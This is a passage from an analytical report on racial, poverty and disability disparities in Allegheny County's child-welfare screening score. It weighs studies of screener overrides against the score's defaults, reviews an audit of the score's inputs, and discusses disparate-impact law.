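Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, while Fogliato and colleagues used the scores staff saw, which the scoring fault had often made too low. Cheng and Chouldechova found that exposure to the fault was associated with race. If the fault lowered Black families' scores more often, that would help explain why the gap is smaller when calculated from the scores staff saw.

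#### Whether staff corrected the score's bias

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern of workers' disagreements with the tool reduced the disparity. They report that workers closed the referrals of 22.3 percent of Black children despite a recommendation to investigate, compared with 17.6 percent of white children. But these are percentages of all referred children, and the tool recommended investigating a far larger share of the Black children.

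Staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same score-based recommendation. When the recommendation was to investigate, staff closed the referral for about 31 percent of Black children and 35 percent of white children. When it was to close the referral, they investigated about 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children.

(The paper gives 29.5 percent as the share of white children whom staff investigated against the score's advice. Its own totals imply about 19.5 percent, and the larger number matches the share whose referrals both staff and score would have closed.)

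The gap narrowed anyway because it shrinks whenever decisions follow the score less closely. If staff had overridden the score at random, as often in each direction as they actually did, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9. The comparison with the score alone is therefore good evidence that strict automation would have widened the raw gap, but not that screeners recognized which Black families the score had treated unfairly.

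Black families are over-represented at the very top of the "high" band, so some of the difference in how staff treated the two groups may reflect higher scores within the band rather than race.

Staff interviews are consistent with the smaller racial gap being mostly unplanned. One supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high when they had long records with public agencies and too low when they didn't. Staff who discount such records will close more high-scoring referrals of Black families, because Black families have more of them on average.

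The researchers observed one referral in which a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The referral scored 20, but the caseworker wanted to close it because the child was no longer at home, a reason unrelated to race.

Five caseworkers consciously took into account bias in who gets reported. One, reviewing a referral about a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals, believed the boy's dentist had failed to report him for years because he was white. The caseworker may have been right, but nobody can check such a belief against the referral, and a screener who is wrong about it will keep making the same mistake.

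Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff responded differently to the score depending on race. A higher score increased the chance of investigation by about the same amount for both groups. But before the tool's launch, referrals involving a Black child were more likely to be investigated than other referrals with the same assessed score and type of allegation. The coefficient of 0.426 would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to about 60 percent.

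The tool's developers object to this comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it "purely theoretical", and the county made a similar objection to the Associated Press in 2022. The objection is fair when the 20-point figure is used to describe what happened to families. It matters less when deciding how strong the tool's defaults should be, because strengthening them brings decisions closer to the simulated rule.

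#### Poverty

The most striking result in the table is that the gap in investigation rates between poor and other referrals almost disappeared in practice. Fogliato and colleagues counted a referral as poor if any child on it lived in a neighborhood where at least 20 percent of households were below the poverty line. Before the tool, staff investigated 66 percent of these referrals and 61 percent of the others.

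The gap fell from 5 points to 1 after the launch, even though the score alone would have produced a gap of 11. The researchers don't attribute the drop to the tool, because their regression showed no significant change for either group after accounting for risk, allegations and other differences.

The regression provides weak evidence of an older pattern, in which the chance of investigation rose faster with the assessed score in poor neighborhoods than elsewhere. In these estimates, staff were more likely to investigate a child from a poor neighborhood than one with the same score from a richer neighborhood when the score was above about 10, and less likely when it was below 10. The estimates are not statistically significant at the researchers' 1 percent threshold.

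Neighborhood is also a rough measure of a family's income, because it misclassifies poor families in prosperous areas and comfortable families in poor ones. No study discussed here compares screening decisions by the family's own income.

### Staff before and after the tool

Comparing staff who had the score with staff who did not is more relevant to what the county gained or lost. The two 2022 papers cover the same months before the launch but report different starting gaps.

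Fogliato and colleagues report that before the tool launched, staff investigated 68 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 59 percent of the rest. Afterward the rates were 62 and 53 percent, so the gap stayed at 9 points. Cheng and colleagues report that the gap fell from 11.3 points (52.5 percent against 41.2) to 9. The first paper counts referrals and the second counts children, but that alone may not explain why the overall screen-in rate fell in the first and rose in the second.

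Cheng and colleagues do not attribute the reduction they found to the tool, because the county gave the score to everyone at once, changed other policies around the same time, and may have received different kinds of referrals in the two periods.

#### The 2026 study

Rittenhouse and colleagues had much more data, covering nearly ten years of GPS referrals. They ended the sample in September 2019, before the pandemic could affect the children's outcomes, and excluded referrals from truancy courts and families with open cases. They counted a referral as Black if it listed any Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black child.

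Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, the two authors who helped build the tool, disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data-analytics consulting company. Replication by researchers with no stake in the tool would be very useful, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

In simplified form, their main regression is:

screened in = b₁Black + b₂After + b₃(Black × After) + year + month + details of the referral

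Black is 1 if the referral involves a Black child, and After is 1 if the referral came after the tool's launch. The coefficient b₁ is the racial gap before the launch, and b₃ is the change in that gap afterward. The details include the allegations, the type of caller, and the number and ages of the children.

The tool affected both groups, so neither is an untreated comparison group. The estimate is therefore valid only if the gap between them would have stayed the same without the tool. If the county had started another effort to reduce racial bias in the summer of 2016, the regression's estimate of the AFST's effect would include the results of that effort.

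| Group of referrals | Gap before | Change after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| All, without adjustment | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| All, adjusted for score and details | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Scores of 18 to 20, adjusted for details | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |

All three changes are unlikely to be due to chance. To compare referrals consistently, the researchers used the scores that the third version of the tool would have given each referral since 2013. Some referrals in the top group therefore did not show a high score or a mandatory flag at the time.

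The unwarranted disparity, which is the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment, also fell. Before the tool, staff were between 8.8 and about 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a comparable white child. Afterward, the gap was between 6.2 and 7.2 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated ranges because they couldn't treat screeners as randomly assigned to families. Their proxy for maltreatment was whether a child would be placed in foster care within six months if left at home.

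By this measure, most of the raw gap was unwarranted both before and after the launch. But the stand-in is crude, because courts remove few children so soon. A child who is hungry every day but would never enter foster care counts as facing no maltreatment. If that kind of neglect is more common in referrals of Black children, for instance because more of their families are poor, some of the disparity classified as unwarranted would be warranted. Bias in placement decisions could also distort the estimate.

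#### The rebound

The gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then rebounded, though the reduction seems to have persisted among the highest-risk referrals.

According to the study's notes, the yearly comparison counts 2016 as the first year with the tool, although the tool only launched in August. The gap was also unusually small from April to June 2016, just before the launch. Some of the fall in 2016 may therefore have happened before any screener saw a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady trend in the earlier quarters, which is reassuring, but the quarterly estimates are noisy.

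The researchers also calculated a racial gap for each of the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls in both periods. Before the tool was introduced, a few screeners had very large gaps. Afterward, the gaps varied much less. The researchers suggest that the tool restrained the most extreme screeners. But part of the earlier variation may be noise, because a gap calculated from only 20 calls can be large by chance.

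#### Removals

A smaller gap in investigations might lead to a smaller gap in removals. Before the tool, referrals involving a Black child were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months. That gap shrank by 1.9 points.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also use CPS referrals, which the score doesn't affect, as a comparison group. They subtracted the change in the racial gap among CPS referrals from the change among GPS referrals. The estimate hardly changed, at 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap. But because the data only went back to 2015, it was less certain and was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

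Investigators never see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The gap in removals between Black and white children could have narrowed because staff investigated fewer Black children at high risk of removal, more white children at high risk, or both.

#### Missed children and needless investigations

To check whether the smaller gap came with more harm to children, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a referral that staff closed but that was followed by a removal within six months. A false positive is an investigation that was not followed by a removal within six months or, under a second definition, one that substantiated no allegation. The table gives the error rates per 10,000 GPS referrals.

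| Error | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal | 150 and 117 | 302 and 270 |
| Investigated, no removal | 3,703 and 3,558 | 4,282 and 4,120 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 2,169 and 1,782 | 2,479 and 2,022 |

Every kind of error became less common for both groups. False negatives fell among high-risk referrals, and false positives fell mainly among low- and medium-risk ones. But investigations without a removal increased among high-risk referrals, as one would expect if staff were sending more of those families for investigation.

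Among CPS referrals, by contrast, investigations that led to no removal became more common for both groups. This makes it less likely that a general change in the courts produced the improvement for GPS referrals, although the county's CPS records start only in 2015.

The figures support the researchers' claim that the smaller gap between Black and white children did not come with more errors for either group. But the racial gap in missed children did not shrink. Both before and after the tool was introduced, staff closed about 150 more referrals per 10,000 that ended in a removal for Black children than for white children. These errors fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children.

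The improvement for Black children is also the least certain. Its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test for a decrease, and the more common two-sided test would give about 0.09. The other two rows are hard to interpret because an investigation can help a family without leading to a removal, and substantiation means little for GPS referrals in Pennsylvania.

### Why the before-and-after findings differ

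Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the tool left racial disparities unchanged, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it cut them by nearly a third. No study has tested the several possible reasons for this difference against each other.

The two studies use very different baselines. Fogliato and colleagues compared the tool's first 17 months with the 19 months before it. The 2026 study's baseline starts in 2010, so about three-quarters of it predates the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it. The 2026 researchers controlled for allegations and types of caller, which should remove some of the effect of that change. Their yearly comparison still shows a fall with 2015 as its reference point, so the long baseline probably isn't the whole explanation.

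The later end date doesn't explain much either. The 2026 study follows referrals for 21 months longer, but the overall gap was growing again by then, so adding those months should have made the measured effect smaller.

Sample size probably matters more. With about 11,000 to 13,000 referrals in each period, chance could easily move the change in the raw gap by 2.5 points in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues also round their figures to whole percentages. Together, chance and rounding could just barely make a true fall of 3.3 points look like no change.

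Their regression offers some support for this. None of its coefficients for a change in the racial gap is significant, but those for high-risk referrals are all negative. For a correctly scored referral with a flag and an assessed score of 19, they sum to −0.48. That would lower a 77 percent chance of investigation for a Black child to about 67 percent, relative to the change for other children. The paper gives no margin of error for this sum, and it could be very wide. But the sum is in the same direction as the 6-point reduction in the 2026 study, so "no change detected" describes the earlier result better than "no change".

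The scoring fault may also have contributed, though neither paper tests this. If the mandatory flag equalized decisions, it can't have done much in 2016 and 2017, when 69 percent of the flags that should have appeared were missing. A study ending in December 2017 would then miss most of the effect.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the fault too quickly. They write that it affected only a small fraction of referrals, but Fogliato and colleagues' own counts show that nearly four in five displayed scores were wrong, though mostly by small amounts. The 2026 study recalculates the scores, which keeps its risk groups consistent over time but doesn't change what screeners saw when they made their decisions.

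But the missing flags don't explain the timing well. If they had weakened the tool's effect, the gap should have fallen most after the county fixed the software. Instead, the overall gap fell at the start, when the flags were missing, and then rebounded. Whether or not the flag appeared, staff also investigated about the same share of the referrals that should have had one. I think chance and differences between the datasets are more likely explanations.

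#### The gap at equal score

Cheng and Chouldechova offer a third account. They found racial differences in screen-in rates at most displayed scores, but attribute them to other differences between referrals, including exposure to the fault. If a displayed 14 should have been a 17 more often for Black children than for other children, staff will investigate a larger share of the Black children with a 14 without treating anyone differently because of race. They also found no sign that the effect of a screener's experience depended on the child's race.

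This result conflicts less than it seems to with the other papers, which find a gap even at equal scores. In the 2026 study, the adjusted gap at equal scores was 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and about 3.3 points afterward. Cheng and Chouldechova used data only from the later period and controlled for more details of each referral, such as which supervisor handled it and which of 237 types of allegation it involved.

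### Whether the evidence favors discretion or defaults

Discretion seems to do better when compared with the score alone, but the before-and-after comparison seems to favor defaults. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default reduces the role of human bias, because the gap shrank most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the software usually defaults to investigation.

That is plausible, but their study can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of the score itself. Staff who see a 19 may investigate more white families because the number surprises them. In the Colorado trial, where the score triggered no default, Grimon and Mills also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Only 4 percent of the children involved with that county's system were Black, so the finding is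 weak evidence about a place like Pittsburgh. Still, it suggests that a default may not be necessary to reduce disparities.

A default also narrows the gap between groups at high scores almost automatically, because little room remains for a difference when staff investigate nearly everyone with a given score. In Allegheny County, screen-in rates rose among the highest-risk referrals. The larger fall in missed white children suggests that staff added white families in particular, who had more often escaped investigation at the same level of risk before the tool. This kind of equality would not reduce investigations of Black families, as a critic who thinks the county investigates too many of them would want.

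Investigating high-scoring families by default can widen the raw racial gap in investigation rates, because the default applies to more Black families. If a county made high scores harder to override, it would probably treat Black and white families with the same score more alike, but it would investigate a larger share of Black families than of white ones. Which result matters more depends on whether the score reflects danger to the child or the family's contact with public agencies.

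If unwarranted disparity is the right measure, the evidence leans toward a default that supervisors can override. That evidence comes from one study by people most of whom have a stake in the tool, and it uses removals as a proxy for danger. The case that discretion reduces bias is even weaker. Before the tool, when screeners had full discretion, the racial gap was at least as large as it was afterward. Since then, their overrides have narrowed the score's racial gap less than random overrides would have.

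In Michigan research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, Baron and colleagues attribute up to 19 percent of the unwarranted disparity in foster placement to call screeners. The rest arises elsewhere in the system, so rules about overrides cannot address it.

### Design choices inside the score

The tool's designers can correct a bias in its scores for every family, whereas a screener can do so only one family at a time. In 2023 the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human-rights questions, published an audit of the second version of the AFST. They used the county's data from 2010 to 2014 and three months of live data from early 2021, and retrained the model with different inputs to see how each choice affected the scores.

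#### One score for the whole household

The tool scores each child but shows staff only a result based on the highest score. The auditors found that individual children's scores were distributed fairly similarly across racial groups, except at the two ends of the scale. The distributions differed more once the tool combined the scores by household. Under the current protocols, the software would have labeled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of non-Black households high-risk.

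The auditors found higher average scores for Black households than for other households of the same size, so having more children only partly explains why Black families in the data get more of these labels. The difference grows with household size. On referrals that listed five or more people, the protocol recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of the others.

Showing a separate score for each child would be a simple change and would help screeners see which children the warning is about. The county has required staff to assess every child on a referral since before the tool existed, which is a good reason to calculate all the scores but not to hide all except the highest.

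#### Records that never expire

Several inputs record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. The auditors call these "ever-in" features and object that families cannot change them.

| Someone on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
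| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

A jail record counts even if the charge never led to a conviction, and enrollment in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, counts even if the person never used it. Nearly every Black household in the data had at least one such record.

Removing these features lowered the model's AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, and removing the juvenile-probation records alone had the same effect. The auditors conclude that including the features is a policy choice, since the model would have been nearly as accurate without them.

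They also found that removing the ever-in features narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations of the largest households only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The remaining inputs evidently contain much of the same information. Removing old records may still be worthwhile, because a teenage offense shouldn't count against a parent forever.

The auditors also question how the developers measured accuracy for each race. The usual AUC compares children only with others of the same race, even though the county uses one scale for everyone. The cross-AUC measures how often the model ranks a child from one group who was later removed above a child from the other group who was not. By that measure, the model did considerably worse for Black people than for others.

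#### Disability

Three inputs in the audited version came from behavioral-health records. One recorded whether the child named as the victim had any history with the county's behavioral-health services, and another recorded the same for the alleged perpetrator. The third counted the days since a parent had last used those services. Many of the conditions these services treat can count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

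The auditors tested one of these inputs by comparing people whose data were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioral-health history. Those with a history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, where no default applies, to 18 and into the high-risk protocol. Removing all the behavioral-health data reduced the AUC by less than 0.01.

The records cover only public services, so a parent treated for depression through the county may get a higher score than one who gets the same treatment from a private therapist. The input therefore penalizes parents who are both ill and low-income, and it could discourage parents from seeking help if they knew about it. According to the auditors, the third version again includes specific diagnoses, as the first did.

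It isn't known whether overrides protect families affected by disability, because none of the studies of screeners' decisions reports results by disability. A screener could set aside a high score that seemed to come from a mother's past treatment for depression, but would have to guess at the cause. A screener might also count the diagnosis against her when the score already reflects it.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. In its earlier response to an ethical analysis it commissioned in 2017, the county called the tool more accurate and inherently more transparent than its existing way of making decisions. The accuracy claim doesn't address the audit's narrower point that the disputed inputs add almost no accuracy.

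### Disparate impact and the federal inquiry

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, from disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face burdens one group much more than others. A practice with a disparate impact can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well.

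A disparate-impact claim would usually start from the raw gap between groups. Evidence on unwarranted disparity would bear on whether that gap is justified, and the auditors' retrained models on whether a better alternative exists. Income is not a protected trait under the main federal civil-rights laws, so the poverty gap would matter to the claim mostly where it overlaps with race or disability.

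Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, as child-welfare agencies do. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone. That left disparate-impact enforcement largely to federal agencies. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed all of them to give it low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI regulations. Under current policy, the federal government is therefore unlikely to bring a case against a hotline tool based only on its racial effects, even if those effects are large.

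Disability claims have a stronger legal basis. The ADA and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act both apply to a county agency, and the AFST has used disabled parents' treatment records as inputs. A complainant could argue that this is disparate treatment, not just a greater effect on disabled parents, and the 2025 changes don't affect disparate treatment claims. The county could reply that a record of using a service isn't the same as a disability, and that the score only informs a decision that people make.

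In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department's civil-rights lawyers were examining the AFST over concerns that it might discriminate against families with disabilities. No settlement, lawsuit or finding that the county broke the law appears to have become public since, and the county continues to use the tool.
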